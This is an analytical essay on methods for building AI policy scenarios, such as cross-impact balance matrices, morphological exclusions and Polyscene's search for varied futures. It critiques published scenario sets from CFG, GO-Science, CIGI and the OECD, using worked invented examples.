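Theodore Gordon and a colleague introduced cross-impact analysis in 1968. According to Weimer-Jehle's *Properties of Cross-Impact Balance Analysis* (2009), critics objected that experts' rough judgements were no basis for complicated calculations. At the start of the 2000s, Weimer-Jehle developed cross-impact balance, a simpler version that needs only addition, and he described it fully in 2006.

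### A worked matrix

The experts score how strongly each state of one driver promotes or hinders each state of another, usually on a scale from −3 to +3. The scores are not probabilities. The following invented example has three drivers with two states each: progress is fast or slow, the public is alarmed or calm, and controls on AI are strict or light.

| If this is the case | Score for fast progress | Score for an alarmed public | Score for strict controls |
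|---|---|---|---|
| Fast progress | – | +2 | −1 |
| Slow progress | – | −2 | 0 |
| Alarmed public | −1 | – | +2 |
| Calm public | +1 | – | −2 |
| Strict controls | −2 | −1 | – |
| Light controls | +2 | +1 | – |

Each driver's other state takes the same score with the opposite sign, so fast progress gives light controls +1. The −1 for strict controls in the first row reflects the fear of falling behind a rival. Strict controls reassure people somewhat, so their effect on alarm is −1.

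A combination of states is consistent, meaning that it sustains itself, if each driver is in the state that the other drivers' current states most support. Let *C*(*a*, *b*) be the score for the effect of state *a* on state *b*. The total for a possible state *b* of one driver is the sum of *C*(*a*, *b*) over the current states *a* of all the other drivers. The combination is consistent if no driver has another state with a higher total than its current one.

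Take fast progress, an alarmed public and light controls. Progress receives −1 from the alarmed public and +2 from light controls, which makes +1 for fast, so fast fits. The public receives +2 and +1, or +3 for alarmed, which fits too. Controls receive −1 from fast progress and +2 from the alarmed public. That makes +1 for strict, but controls are light in this combination, so it fails. The same sums for all eight combinations give this table:

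| Progress, public, controls | Progress should be | Public should be | Controls should be | Out of place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast, calm, light | fast (+3) | alarmed (+3) | light (+3) | public |
| Fast, alarmed, light | fast (+1) | alarmed (+3) | strict (+1) | controls |
| Fast, alarmed, strict | slow (+3) | alarmed (+1) | strict (+1) | progress |
| Slow, alarmed, strict | slow (+3) | calm (+3) | strict (+2) | public |
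| Slow, calm, strict | slow (+1) | calm (+3) | light (+2) | controls |
| Slow, calm, light | fast (+3) | calm (+1) | light (+2) | progress |
| Fast, calm, strict | slow (+1) | alarmed (+1) | light (+3) | all three |
| Slow, alarmed, light | fast (+1) | calm (+1) | strict (+2) | all three |

None of the eight combinations is stable. In each of the first six rows, one driver doesn't fit the others, and changing it to fit gives the next row, with the sixth leading back to the first. This produces a six-step cycle in which people become alarmed at fast progress, the government tightens controls, progress slows, people calm down, the government relaxes controls, and progress picks up again.

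What happens to the combinations in the last two rows depends on which drivers change first. If all three change at once, the two combinations alternate forever. If only the driver under the greatest strain changes, both join the six-step cycle. Weimer-Jehle describes four such rules for what changes first, and shows that they always agree on which combinations are consistent but can produce different cycles. A planner can therefore trust the finding that no combination here is stable more than the exact order of the steps. The steps also have no fixed length, so one might take a month and the next ten years.

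In a cycle, the inspection agency would have to survive the calm years, when a minister looking for savings would question the need for so many inspectors.

If the race between governments gets fiercer, so that fast progress gives strict controls −3 instead of −1, then strict controls in the second row receive −3 and +2. The total is −1, so light controls fit. Fast progress, an alarmed public and light controls are now the only stable future, and all eight starting points lead to it if the driver under the greatest strain always moves first. In this future, the public stays alarmed but governments keep controls light, because their fear of one another outweighs the public's alarm.

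A score of −2 would have been enough, since controls would then tie. Every score can be tested this way. The matrix has twelve scores, so there are 24 ways to change one of them by a single point, and only two of these produce a stable future. One makes fast progress count a point more against strict controls, and the other makes public alarm count a point less in their favour. Both concern what governments do when AI is advancing fast and voters are frightened, so the experts should spend their time on that question.

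Three drivers hardly need a formal method, but the same sums work for more. Weimer-Jehle gives the example of five people who influence one another's opinions and can each agree, disagree or be indifferent. Of the 243 combinations, two are consistent. Tom and Ray, two of the five, hold the same opinion in both, although neither directly influences the other. This would be difficult to see from the scores.

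He showed mathematically that multiplying every score a driver receives by the same positive number does not change the outcome. In a workshop, the people scoring influences on public opinion can therefore give threes more readily than the people scoring influences on the law, as long as each group scores consistently.

One objection is that influences don't always add up. For example, an alarmed public might get strict controls only if there has also been a serious accident. Weimer-Jehle proved that the method can represent any system with a finite number of states, including this one, but it may need extra helper drivers. Each adds a row and a column to fill in.

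Cross-impact balance also identifies a stable future without showing the sequence of events that leads to it, as Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi (2026) point out in *Polyscene*. A planner who uses a matrix therefore has to work out the order of events separately. The researchers' own program maps possible events and the conditions for each, then searches for sequences. Given the relations among six countries on 1 January 2021 and a limit of five events, it found sequences that put five of the 15 pairs of countries at war, and three of those wars had broken out by January 2026. This is less impressive than it sounds, because the researchers published after those three wars had begun and could have been influenced by them when they wrote the program's rules.

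### Where the scores come from

The Cascade Institute's *Cross-Impact Balance Analysis (CIB)*, which applies the method to crises that affect several global systems at once, lists literature reviews, consultations with experts and experienced estimation as sources for the scores. *Cross-Impact Balance Analysis Lab*, from ZIRIUS, the Stuttgart research centre where the method originated, recommends the method for subjects that people understand only qualitatively and that are too complex to work out in one's head, typically in energy, climate and sustainability. AI also seems to be such a subject, but experts have less evidence to base their scores on, because no public has yet lived through ten years of rapidly improving AI, whereas energy researchers have observed several oil shocks.

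Scoring also takes a lot of time and money. Ross and Ross (2026), in *AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance*, a preprint without peer review, say that this limits how many drivers a small project can include. They add that the majority or a few dominant people can decide the scores, and that hardly anyone records the dissent. Their study of Germany's energy transition has 15 drivers with three states each, which requires nine scores for each of 210 pairs, or 1,890 in total.

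A single language model did the scoring by playing five experts, in fields ranging from regulation to public behaviour, with instructions to argue and not agree too quickly. The panel settled the scope first, then the drivers, their states, the scores, and finally the starting point and any combinations to forbid. This order would also be sensible for human panels. Unusually, anyone can look up the reasons for a score in the transcripts, which run to more than 250,000 words.

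But five expert characters played by one model draw on the same training data and probably make the same mistakes, so their agreement is even weaker evidence than agreement within a small circle of human specialists. Ross and Ross mention that a different model could play each expert, which might help a little. A model's scores seem most useful as a first draft for humans to challenge.

Any panel can use their other idea. Experts rate their confidence in each score from 1 to 5, and the computer runs the analysis many times, drawing each score at random from a range around the experts' figure. The range is narrow when confidence is high (a standard deviation of 0.2) and wide when it is low (1.5). In the invented example, suppose the −1 for race pressure has the lowest confidence, the other scores stay fixed, and the draws follow a normal distribution. The stable future then appears in about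 a quarter of the runs, compared with almost none if the −1 has the highest confidence. A group that can't agree on a score can still report how much the disagreement affects the results.

### How CFG cut 25 drivers to nine

CFG chose its original 25 drivers because a change in any of them could alter large decisions, such as where to invest billions or whether to sign an international agreement. (Its published tables list 22.) It then kept the nine that it thought would each add something new, because they depended on one another as little as possible:

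- AI agents that can do ordinary office tasks
- automated AI research
- guardrails against misuse
- a method for keeping very capable AI to its developers' goals
- a narrow American lead over China
- one developer clearly ahead of the rest
- powerful models that anyone can download
- an escalating rivalry between the American and Chinese governments
- a binding international safety agreement

CFG set the other drivers aside as either "upstream" or "downstream". Upstream drivers, in CFG's view, matter mainly through their effect on the nine. One is a public backlash, in which more than 70 percent of American, European and Chinese citizens want to shut down AI progress completely. CFG reasoned that a backlash would make it more likely that a safety agreement is reached and that companies stop building larger models. Downstream drivers are mostly consequences of the nine. CFG put job loss here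 because it depends largely on how autonomous AI systems become, which the automated AI research driver partly covers.

There are good reasons to cut the number of drivers. CFG did not score a cross-impact matrix, but if scoring each driver's effect on each other driver took five minutes, a matrix would take 50 hours for 25 drivers and six hours for nine. Few ministers would read a map of 25 drivers with 600 possible arrows. Listing a cause and its immediate effect as separate drivers can also make one change look like two.

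The drawback is that the two labels imply that influence runs in one direction. CFG defines public backlash as people wanting to stop AI because they fear the technology or its implications. Backlash is therefore an effect of AI as well as a cause of later changes, and job loss is a likely reason for it. The full list of drivers contained a loop in which AI agents take jobs, people turn against AI, governments sign an agreement, and AI research slows. The shortened list keeps the agents, the agreement and the research, but omits the job losses and public backlash that connect the agents to the agreement.

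The invented matrix illustrates how much this can matter. In it, the public is downstream of progress and upstream of controls, so a planner might drop it for either reason. With only progress and controls left, and the scores between them unchanged, two futures become stable: fast progress with light controls, and, by a tie, slow progress with strict controls. The cycle disappears, and a planner looking at the smaller map would conclude that the world settles into one of these two futures.

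To remove a driver without breaking the loop, a planner should first find the influences that pass through it and add them to the remaining scores. For example, fast progress gives strict controls −1 directly, but it also alarms the public, which gives them +2, so the planner can replace the −1 with +1. Slow progress has a direct score of 0, but it keeps the public calm, which gives strict controls −2, so its score becomes −2. With these scores, the two remaining drivers have no stable combination and repeat a four-step cycle.

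The labels are also less reliable than they look. CFG calls a "discontinuous take-off" upstream, but defines it as a developer going from half-automated AI research to superintelligence in less than a month, which could hardly happen without automated AI research. It also puts a Chinese move against Taiwan upstream, because it would disrupt the supply of chips, but adds that China might do this out of fear of falling behind in AI, which would make the move a consequence of the American lead. More generally, *Stability of cross impact matrices* shows numerically that the ranking of drivers in an impact matrix, and so their classification, can change significantly and does not always settle. It advises caution in such cases.

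CFG's storylines restore some of the missing reactions. In its Diplomacy scenario, for example, a major AI incident sharply slows growth in the computing power used to train models. But a reaction added during writing appears only in the scenarios whose writers thought of it, and nobody has checked whether it belongs in the others.

### Is society only on the receiving end?

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026), a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, argues that AI futures should be modelled as branching paths on which technical and social changes shape each other, rather than treating society as something that AI happens to. He mainly criticises two 2025 papers, one by Atoosa Kasirzadeh and one by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, in which people gradually lose control to AI without any sudden takeover. Both papers include feedback loops, but Jedlička finds that all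 of them make things worse. Neither paper has a loop in which people notice what is happening and push back hard enough to change it.

He considers this implausible because people have pushed back before. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers broke threshing machines in the early 1830s. In 2023 American screenwriters went on strike partly over AI. He adds that the people whose jobs are now at risk are often skilled professionals, who may be better at organising. Others may side with AI because they work for AI companies or have become attached to an AI companion, so he expects conflict between the two groups more than a united resistance.

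The history supports only part of this. It gives good reason to expect resistance, but Jedlička acknowledges that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived. Kulveit and colleagues expect little effective revolt because they think the state's security forces, equipped with AI, would keep it in check. The disagreement is over the score for how much public anger slows AI down once the police also have AI, and history offers little evidence on that.

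Jedlička's most useful idea for a map is that people react to what they expect. He uses the term "social singularity" for the point at which the mere expectation of a technological breakthrough changes society enough to redirect the technology. Similarly, a bank can fail because its customers believe it will. A planner can add a belief to the map as a driver, such as "most members of parliament think AGI will arrive within five years", and draw arrows from it to strikes, laws and military budgets. The belief would affect these even if AGI were decades away.

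He admits that he does not offer a systematic procedure for building scenarios. He also accepts that physical limits, such as the supply of energy, constrain every future regardless of how people feel. A cross-impact matrix could supply part of the missing procedure, because its users must enter a number for each influence of society on technology.

One-way maps may also affect policy. *The Stories We Govern By* (2025) argues that popular accounts of AI present its path as predetermined, and that this narrows the debate to extreme options. People worried about extinction call for centralised control, enthusiasts reject regulation, and some critics conclude that reform is pointless. The argument is plausible, because an official whose map shows no arrow from government to technology has little reason to look for a moderate policy that might work.

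Researchers in the Netherlands worked on the same problem well before the current interest in AI. *Constructive Technology Assessment and Socio-Technical Scenarios* (Rip and te Kulve, 2008) describes scenarios in which a technology and the organisations around it develop together. Scenario writers start from what companies, regulators and customers are already doing, identify commitments that are becoming hard to reverse, and work out where these might lead. The people involved then discuss the scenarios in workshops and reconsider their own strategies. Te Kulve and Rip studied nanotechnology in food packaging as a case. Suppose that packaging firms are waiting for clear rules, the regulator is waiting for a product to assess, and supermarkets are waiting to see whether shoppers object. The technology could be ready for years without being used, and a map with only technical drivers would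 not explain why.

Attention to commitments also corrects a weakness of the worked matrix, which lets every driver move back as easily as it moved forward. Real changes are often harder to undo. Jedlička mentions that the United States had more than twenty incompatible railway gauges before the Civil War, and that the Union's victory helped make one of them the standard. Nobody can take back an AI model once people have downloaded it. A planner should mark such drivers as one-way and check whether a cycle still works if they cannot move back.

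Techno-moral scenarios also let people's values change. According to 4TU, a federation of Dutch technical universities, most scenarios treat moral beliefs as unaffected by technology. 4TU also says that scenarios leave out controversy and handle moral questions haphazardly, because technologists usually supply the assessments. In *Anticipating the Interaction between Technology and Morality*, Boenink (2011) calls the neglected effects "soft impacts", meaning changes in roles, responsibilities, norms and identities. She tries the approach on the case of medical experiments with human beings.

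In *Exploring the interaction between technology and morality*, Stemerding, Swierstra and Boenink (2010) first examined the history of screening whole populations for disease and how moral views had shaped it, then wrote a scenario about tests for genetic risks of common diseases. As the tests spread in the scenario, taking one increasingly becomes a private decision, which strengthens people's belief that such decisions ought to be private. A public health official who judged the scenario by today's values would miss that the patients in it hold somewhat different ones.

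In a matrix, a change in values can alter the scores. The +2 from an alarmed public to strict controls depends on frightened people wanting the government to step in. A generation that has grown up confiding in AI companions might be just as frightened of AI in general but still be furious at any inspector who threatened to switch off their own companions. If the +2 dropped to 0, the combination of fast progress, an alarmed public and light controls would become stable without any increase in race pressure. For scenarios that run more than about ten years, the matrix is worth scoring twice, once for today's public and once for the people who will be adults at the end.

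### Signs of a bad map

A planner can find most faults in a map in an afternoon, starting with the arrows that point to a technical driver. If none of them comes from voters, courts, insurers or governments, the map shows a technology that nobody can influence. The scenarios would then help a government cope with AI but not steer it. The government should ask whether the group believed that nobody could influence AI or just never filled in that part of the table.

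A team can find vague drivers by giving the definitions to two people who weren't at the workshop and asking each to mark the state of every driver in each of the past five years. Where their answers differ, the definition needs rewriting. This check would probably have caught CFG's two versions of the American lead.

The group should test each score by having one person give the reason for it in a sentence and another argue for the opposite sign. Some scores will have to change. In the invented matrix, the effect of fast progress on strict controls is scored −1 because governments fear their rivals, but +1 would be equally plausible because fast progress also frightens officials. Changing the score to +1 leaves the six-step cycle unchanged, while changing it to −2 creates a stable future. The group can therefore leave the sign unsettled and argue about how strong the race pressure is. It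 should agree on the scores before anyone does the calculations, because it is tempting to adjust a number when the answer looks wrong.

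## Choosing a few scenarios from many combinations

Even a short list of drivers allows far too many futures to present. CFG kept nine yes/no drivers, which can combine in 2⁹, or 512, ways, but a minister will read perhaps five scenarios. Planners can cut the number by building the scenarios on only two drivers, by removing combinations that contradict themselves, or by having a program search for futures with different outcomes. All three methods rely heavily on the planner's judgement, and someone who sees only the finished scenarios can't tell how heavily.

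### Two axes and four worlds

In the simplest method, a workshop group picks two drivers that seem important to the decision and very uncertain. It draws them as crossing lines with an extreme state at each end, and writes one scenario for each quarter. Abdelwahed and colleagues illustrate this with a simplified version of Shell's situation in 1972. One driver is whether the oil-producing countries act together, and the other is whether war breaks out in the Middle East. United producers impose an embargo if there is a war, while economic growth continues if the producers are divided and there is peace. The World Economic Forum's *Four Futures for Jobs in the New Economy* (2026) also uses two trends, in AI and in talent, and looks ahead to 2030.

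A group can build a two-by-two scenario grid in a day, and people remember its four worlds. Anyone can check how the worlds follow from the two axes. The grid also makes the group write about combinations that nobody had thought of.

The two-driver method works well only if the drivers can vary separately. Suppose a group chooses AI progress (fast or slow) and job losses (heavy or light), and thinks each state is equally likely. If the drivers are unrelated, each of the four combinations has a 25 percent chance. But if fast progress comes with heavy losses nine times out of ten, and slow progress comes with light losses just as often, those two combinations have a 45 percent chance each and the other two have 5 percent each. A group that divides its time equally among the four would then spend half of it on two scenarios with a combined 10 percent chance.

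Working on an unlikely quarter of the grid may still be worthwhile. In its 2026 update, GO-Science added a scenario called Augmented Growth, in which AI can do most of what a remote worker does but many people keep their jobs. Social, legal and practical limits, including a shortage of computing power, keep humans involved in most tasks. The scenario is useful because it explains why such capable AI might not cause the job losses people would usually expect. If a group can't think of a similar explanation for an unlikely quarter, it should replace one of the axes.

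A third driver can also matter more than either axis. Suppose the workshop for the AI inspection agency chooses as its axes when the hospital-hacking system arrives and whether anyone can download it. The invented figures below show how many inspectors the country would need.

| When and how the system arrives | Hospitals are still easy to break into | AI has already repaired most hospital software |
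|---|---|---|
| Before 2032, free to download | 400 | 40 |
| Before 2032, on a company's servers | 250 | 30 |
| After 2032, free to download | 200 | 30 |
| After 2032, on a company's servers | 150 | 20 |

The workshop didn't choose hospital software as an axis, so all four stories assume it stays as it is today. The group therefore sees only the left-hand column and concludes that the country needs at least 150 inspectors whatever happens. In the right-hand column, where the software changes, the country never needs more than 40. The group can't find the mistake by comparing the four stories, because they all share the same assumption.

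### Morphological analysis

Morphological analysis keeps more of the drivers. The group lists the possible states of each driver, checks every pair of states for contradictions, and discards any combination that contains a contradictory pair. Norway has used the method to plan its security policy.

Checking drivers in pairs keeps the work manageable. Nine yes/no drivers form 36 pairs, and each pair has four combinations of states, so the group makes 144 judgements instead of one for each of the 512 full combinations. Ruling out one pair of states removes 128 of those full combinations. With 25 drivers, the group would make 1,200 judgements instead of more than 33 million.

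Some contradictions appear only when three drivers are considered together. Nine drivers form 84 groups of three with eight combinations each, which adds 672 judgements. At a minute per judgement, the pairs take about two and a half hours and the groups of three take another eleven, so most teams will probably check only the three-way combinations that look suspicious.

For its first set of AI scenarios, developed in 2023, GO-Science took five uncertainties with two extremes each, which gave 32 combinations. It then tested every extreme against every other for consistency, which left 13. Experts still had to decide which of these were worth writing, and they voted for the five they thought most diverse and informative.

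### From 512 combinations to 210

CFG used the same method in 2024 and published four exclusions. It ruled out:

- no automated AI research together with no method for keeping very capable AI to its developers' goals (alignment, for short)
- a clear front-runner together with a narrow American lead over China and no international safety agreement
- one pairing of powerful open-weight models, which anyone can download, with the guardrails against misuse
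- an escalating rivalry between the American and Chinese governments without automated AI research

CFG did not publish how many combinations remained, but they are easy to count because the drivers fall into separate groups. No exclusion involves AI agents that can do office tasks, so both states of that driver remain. Three of the four combinations of open-weight models and guardrails remain, as do seven of the eight combinations of the front-runner, the American lead and the safety agreement.

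Automated research, alignment and rivalry also have eight combinations, of which five remain. If research is automated, all four combinations of the other two drivers remain. If it isn't, the only one left is that somebody has solved alignment and there is no rivalry. The total is 2 × 3 × 7 × 5 = 210.

So the published exclusions leave 41 percent of the combinations. By coincidence, GO-Science's 13 out of 32 is also 41 percent.

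CFG contradicts itself about open-weight models. It says it left out futures in which powerful open-weight models exist without large-scale misuse, because futures with misuse matter more to policymakers. But the pairing it lists as excluded is powerful open-weight models with guardrails that fail, which removes the misuse it wanted to keep. Either exclusion leaves 210 combinations, because each removes one of the four ways to pair these two factors. Applying both would remove powerful open-weight models altogether and leave 140. The finished scenarios match CFG's explanation, not the listed pairing. In its Decentralised mayhem ending, a research collective breaks the safeguards on an open-weight model, uncensored versions spread online, and hackers use them for a wave of attacks.

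Neither version quite fits the driver's definition, which covers guardrails in closed models and biological design tools. Criminals could misuse a model they had downloaded even if all those guardrails worked.

### Which exclusions are logical?

A logical exclusion removes something that cannot happen. None of CFG's four fully meets that standard.

| What CFG excluded | What the exclusion assumes | Combinations left without it |
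|---|---|---|
| No automated research and no alignment | Less capable AI does little harm by pursuing the wrong goals | 252 |
| A front-runner, a narrow American lead and no agreement | The front-runner is American | 240 |
| Open-weight models with one state of the guardrails | Policymakers learn more from futures with misuse | 280 |
| Rivalry without automated research | Governments race only for AI that speeds up its own development | 252 |

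The front-runner exclusion comes closest. If an American company is a year ahead of everyone, it is a year ahead of China, so the American lead isn't narrow. But CFG allows the front-runner to be any company or government. If a Chinese company were a year ahead, the Americans would be behind, which satisfies CFG's definition of a narrow lead. Ruling this out is a guess about China. It may be a good guess, but a European minister might want to see a scenario in which it is wrong.

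The exclusion of rivalry is also a political guess. CFG argues that governments would not make AI a national security priority without the runaway gains that automated research could bring. But the United States and the Soviet Union raced to build nuclear missiles, even though those missiles could not be used to design better ones. Governments could also compete over AI for its use in drones or cyberattacks.

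The alignment exclusion is about relevance, since CFG says alignment is a less critical concern when research isn't automated. But taken literally, it removes every future in which research isn't automated and nobody has solved alignment, which was the state of the world when CFG was writing. Keeping those futures and ignoring alignment in them would have been clearer, and the count would still be 210.

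The exclusions also raise the share of combinations in which research is automated, from half of the original 512 to 80 percent (168) of the remaining 210, because two of the four exclusions apply only to futures without automated research. A planner who picked ten of the remaining combinations at random would get about eight with automated research, and might mistake this for evidence that fast progress is likely.

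Some of the 210 remaining combinations are odd. In 84, AI agents can speed up AI research threefold but can't reliably do ordinary office tasks. In 48, the American and Chinese governments are racing for a decisive advantage while bound by an agreement that restricts the most powerful models. CFG could reasonably defend the second group, since a race may lead to an agreement and CFG's drivers record whether something has happened but not when. The two groups overlap, so removing both would still leave 102 combinations.

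### From 210 to ten

Reducing the remaining 210 combinations to ten by logic alone would have required many more exclusions. It would take about eleven if each one removed a quarter of the combinations left.

CFG instead looked for "must-have" futures, such as one in which the United States and China come into conflict over AI. It asked whether changing another driver, such as the availability of open-weight models, would alter what the story meant for policymakers. If not, it merged the variation into another scenario. CFG says it had no fixed number in mind but aimed for no more than ten. It produced ten initial storylines, or one for every 21 surviving combinations.

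This is a sensible way to choose, but outsiders can't repeat it. Another team could start from the same 210 combinations and defend a different set of ten scenarios. CFG acknowledges that its judgements of plausibility and relevance depend on who makes them, and that grouping lost some variations. It could have helped readers more by listing the combinations each scenario represents and those no scenario covers.

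CFG sorts its five published scenarios by whether progress is fast or gradual and whether one actor or several control advanced AI. This two-axis grid helps readers navigate the scenarios, but it leaves out alignment, guardrails and most of the other drivers CFG used to build them.

### Searching for futures that end differently

Abdelwahed and colleagues treat choosing scenarios as a search for variety. In their program, Polyscene, the analyst lists the events that could happen, what must be true before each one, and what each one changes. The analyst also enters the starting situation, what each actor wants, what the client cares about, which drivers distinguish one future from another, and how the client expects those drivers to turn out. Each story can contain only a limited number of events.

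The program considers every chain of events within the budget and keeps those that pass five tests:

- Two facts that the analyst has marked as incompatible are never true at once.
- Every actor has a reason for acting, such as a goal, a reply to somebody else's move, or preparation for a later step.
- The events form one story, so an accident has to lead somebody to act.
- Something the client cares about ends up different from how it started.
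- At least one driver ends in a state that the client did not expect.

It then returns one story for each different set of final driver states, so two stories that reach the same final states by different routes count as one.

In the Shell example, there are 14 possible chains of at most three events, counting the one in which nothing happens. The program rejects ten because they include a war or a split among the producers that leads nobody to act, and two more because they leave the oil-importing country as well off as before. The remaining two are the embargo and continued growth. If a fourth event is allowed, the program also finds a future with divided producers and a war. However many events are allowed, it never returns a future with united producers at peace, because Shell expected that one.

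The researchers tested Polyscene on relations among six countries, starting from 1 January 2021, with 65 kinds of event. The five-event run produced eight different outcomes, which together included wars between five of the 15 pairs of countries. Three of those wars had broken out by January 2026, and none of the other ten pairs had fought. Five pairs picked at random would have had about a 2 percent chance of including all three wars. But the pairs were not equally likely to fight. The program started with Iran already hostile to Israel and the United States, and a newspaper reader in 2021 might well have picked the same three wars.

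The program found five outcomes when it could use four events and eleven when it could use seven. The war between Russia and Ukraine overlapped with the fighting between Iran and the United States in June 2025, but the program found no future containing both wars until it could use seven events.

The other test covered disruptions on four shipping routes. The Suez Canal run included container ships avoiding the Red Sea, which they began doing in December 2023. It did not include the factory stoppages that followed in January 2024, when Tesla, Volvo, Suzuki and Michelin halted European plants because parts or materials were late. In the model, a factory stops only after a disruption, three late deliveries and two withdrawals from its stock, which is more than the five events allowed. A manufacturer using the set would have prepared for longer voyages but not for a plant stoppage.

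In the Panama Canal run, the program correctly found that ships would divert, but it gave the cause as a blockage instead of drought. It also sent the ships around South America, whereas the shipping company Maersk moved some cargo across Panama by rail, which the researchers hadn't included in the model. They present both tests as illustrations, which is fair.

Polyscene also uses a crude test of difference, counting two futures as different if any driver ends differently. Iran and the United States are at war in four of the eight outcomes from the six-country run, and Iran is fighting at least one opponent in six. A planner who wanted four scenarios would still have to choose among the outcomes. The program's main advantage is that it doesn't favour familiar futures over strange ones. The conflict run took about eight seconds on a laptop, but someone first had to write the 65 event types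 and their rules.

### Four published sets

*AI National Security Scenarios* (Cass-Beggs and da Mota) combines five speeds of AI progress with two levels of control over AI and three possible numbers of leading developers. It reports on a workshop that the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, held with the Canadian government in March 2025 for about 30 officials, researchers and people from the AI industry. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026), written for the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, describes how AI innovation might advance or slow down.

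| Set | Drivers | Combinations | Scenarios | Among what it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFG | Nine, yes or no | 512 | Five, with two endings each | An AI race without automated research |
| GO-Science, 2026 edition | Six, scored from 1 to 5 | 15,625 | Five | British policy; very capable AI that few people use |
| Cass-Beggs and da Mota | Three, with five, two and three states | 30 | Five | Less capable AI that escapes control |
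| Hobbs and colleagues | AI progress | – | Four | Detailed impacts, which it leaves to later analysis |

Which combinations a scenario set omits matters more than how many drivers it uses. In their CIGI scenarios, Cass-Beggs and da Mota leave out AI that is below human level and can't be controlled, because control seems easier when systems are weaker. But in GO-Science's Open Frontier scenario, AI progress slows and rogue systems still do serious harm. Canadian officials who used only the CIGI set would miss that possibility, so the British set would be a useful supplement.

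GO-Science also leaves a gap in its scenarios by generally assuming that people use AI more as it improves, which links two of its six drivers. It acknowledges that AI could become very capable while laws, costs or habits keep most people from using it. Job losses might then be small. For a ministry planning retraining, that could be the most useful scenario to add.

These sets also aren't fully independent, even though they have different publishers. Both CIGI authors and two of the OECD authors, Hobbs and Docherty, gave feedback on CFG's drafts.

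By late 2026, the slow scenarios match events least well. In CFG's Plateau scenario, investment is drying up and progress is flattening by now. GO-Science reported in June 2026 that the largest technology firms had more than doubled their capital spending between 2023 and 2025, and that by February AI could complete software tasks that take a person about 12 hours, with a success rate of roughly 50%. In CIGI's slowest scenario, AI Stall, AI in 2030 is similar to AI in 2025 in one part of the report and slightly better than AI in 2026 in another. The first description is already wrong. Cass-Beggs and da Mota call the scenario "highly unrealistic" and keep it to mark the lower limit.

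GO-Science's slow scenarios are safer because progress in them slows only after 2028, and even the lowest capability score means AI much better than today's. So a ministry that says it has tested a plan against "slow AI progress" should specify which version it used.

The faster scenarios have had less chance to be proved wrong, since many of their big events come in 2027 or later. One detail in CFG's Big AI already looks doubtful, which is that a hardware shortage leaves China lagging in 2026. GO-Science says that China now leads in open-weight models and has ended America's uncontested lead. GO-Science's own 2026 scenarios are four months old, so there is little to check yet. They replaced an edition published 14 months earlier, in April 2025.

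### How many to keep

All four sets have four or five scenarios, and Abdelwahed and colleagues say that workshops usually produce three to five. Readers' attention limits the number, since there are plenty of distinct futures. A result from the mathematics of error-correcting codes shows that nine yes/no drivers allow a set of 20 combinations in which any two differ on at least four drivers, but ministry officials would not read 20 stories.

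A better way to choose scenarios is by what they imply for the decision. Two futures can share a scenario if they call for the same action for the same reasons, but a future that calls for a different action should have its own, even if it differs on only one driver.

When planners order three or five scenarios from slow to fast, readers tend to treat the middle one as the forecast. A pleasant middle scenario can easily make this worse. Augmented Growth is the third of GO-Science's five scenarios. In it, AI progress simply continues and brings an economic boom, with humans still in charge of most tasks. GO-Science added it to balance risks with opportunities, which is a fair aim. But an official who wants to change nothing could choose it as the reasonable view and treat the other four as extremes, even though it depends on countries agreeing safety standards and on many new jobs appearing.

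Cass-Beggs and da Mota avoid this by favouring extreme futures, which they say governments neglect. Three of their five scenarios involve AI far beyond human ability. A sceptical official may dismiss all three and keep only the other two. Polyscene's rule against the expected future also goes too far, because a plan has to work if things turn out as expected, too.

Using an even number of scenarios helps a little, since none is in the middle. It probably helps more to name and order scenarios by what causes them, and to give each one a serious problem for the client. For the inspection agency, the futures in the earlier table, plus one in which the system never arrives, could become four scenarios:

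- **Early arrival.** The hacking system appears in 2029, six years before a full agency could open. Only a training scheme that starts now would help in time.
- **Late arrival.** It appears in 2036, and a full agency approved in 2027 is ready for it.
- **Repaired hospitals.** It appears in 2031, after AI has fixed most hospital software. Hospitals need few inspectors, but attackers turn to schools and water companies.
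- **No arrival.** No such system exists before 2038, and a full agency would have to justify its budget every year.

Whether anyone can download the system can then vary within the first two stories, much as CFG gives each of its scenarios two endings.

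## Writing storylines and playing them out

The inspection agency's four scenarios still only list conditions. In Early arrival, a system that lets amateurs hack hospitals appears in 2029 and no agency is ready. The minister can't tell from this what would be happening in the spring of 2028, or who would be asking for what. A storyline adds dated events and explains why people cause them. Planners can write one themselves, or assign roles and have people play them.

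### Turning states into events

It helps to fill in a table before writing any prose. This one is for Early arrival, with invented details.

| Date | Event | Motive | Constraint | Possible branch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2028 | Company A finds that its unreleased AI system can guide an amateur into a hospital's network. It delays the release. | It fears lawsuits. | It has promised investors a new product this year. | It warns the government. |
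| February 2029 | Company B releases a similar system with weak safeguards. | It has six months of cash left. | Only three of its staff can test safeguards. | An investor gives it another year. |
| May 2029 | Two students use the system to shut down a hospital's scanners. | They want a ransom. | They can only break into old software. | The hospital updates its software in April. |
| September 2029 | Parliament lets inspectors block the release of AI systems. | Voters are frightened and an election is near. | Hardly anyone in the country can test such a system. | The government falls before the vote. |

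The minister's own decision of June 2027 is not in the table because the storyline tests it. If the minister chose the training scheme, there might be 40 inspectors to enforce the new law, whereas choosing the full agency would leave a half-finished building.

If the writer can't give a motive for an event, it is probably there for the sake of the plot. Missing constraints are harder to notice. In weak storylines, governments pass any law they like within a month, and AI companies never run short of money, chips or staff. Most branches don't need their own storylines. The writer should follow a branch only if it would change what the minister ought to do.

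The next step is to check the events against the map of influences. Suppose an early draft has Parliament pass the law in 2028, before any attack. In the invented matrix used earlier, fast progress and a calm public together score −3 for strict controls, so the map does not support the law. Once the attack has alarmed the public, the total is +1, so the attack has to come first.

Some conditions must hold for as long as an event lasts, and these are easy to miss when you check a storyline one step at a time. Abdelwahed and colleagues point out that an oil embargo requires the producers to stay united from the day it starts until it ends.

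Dates need checking too, especially for anything physical. A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog told the group that it was good at "bits" but ignorant of "atoms", and should ask people who design robots and chips how long each step takes. That advice is sensible, but the engineers may be too cautious, so it also helps to ask them what would have to change for the work to go twice as fast.

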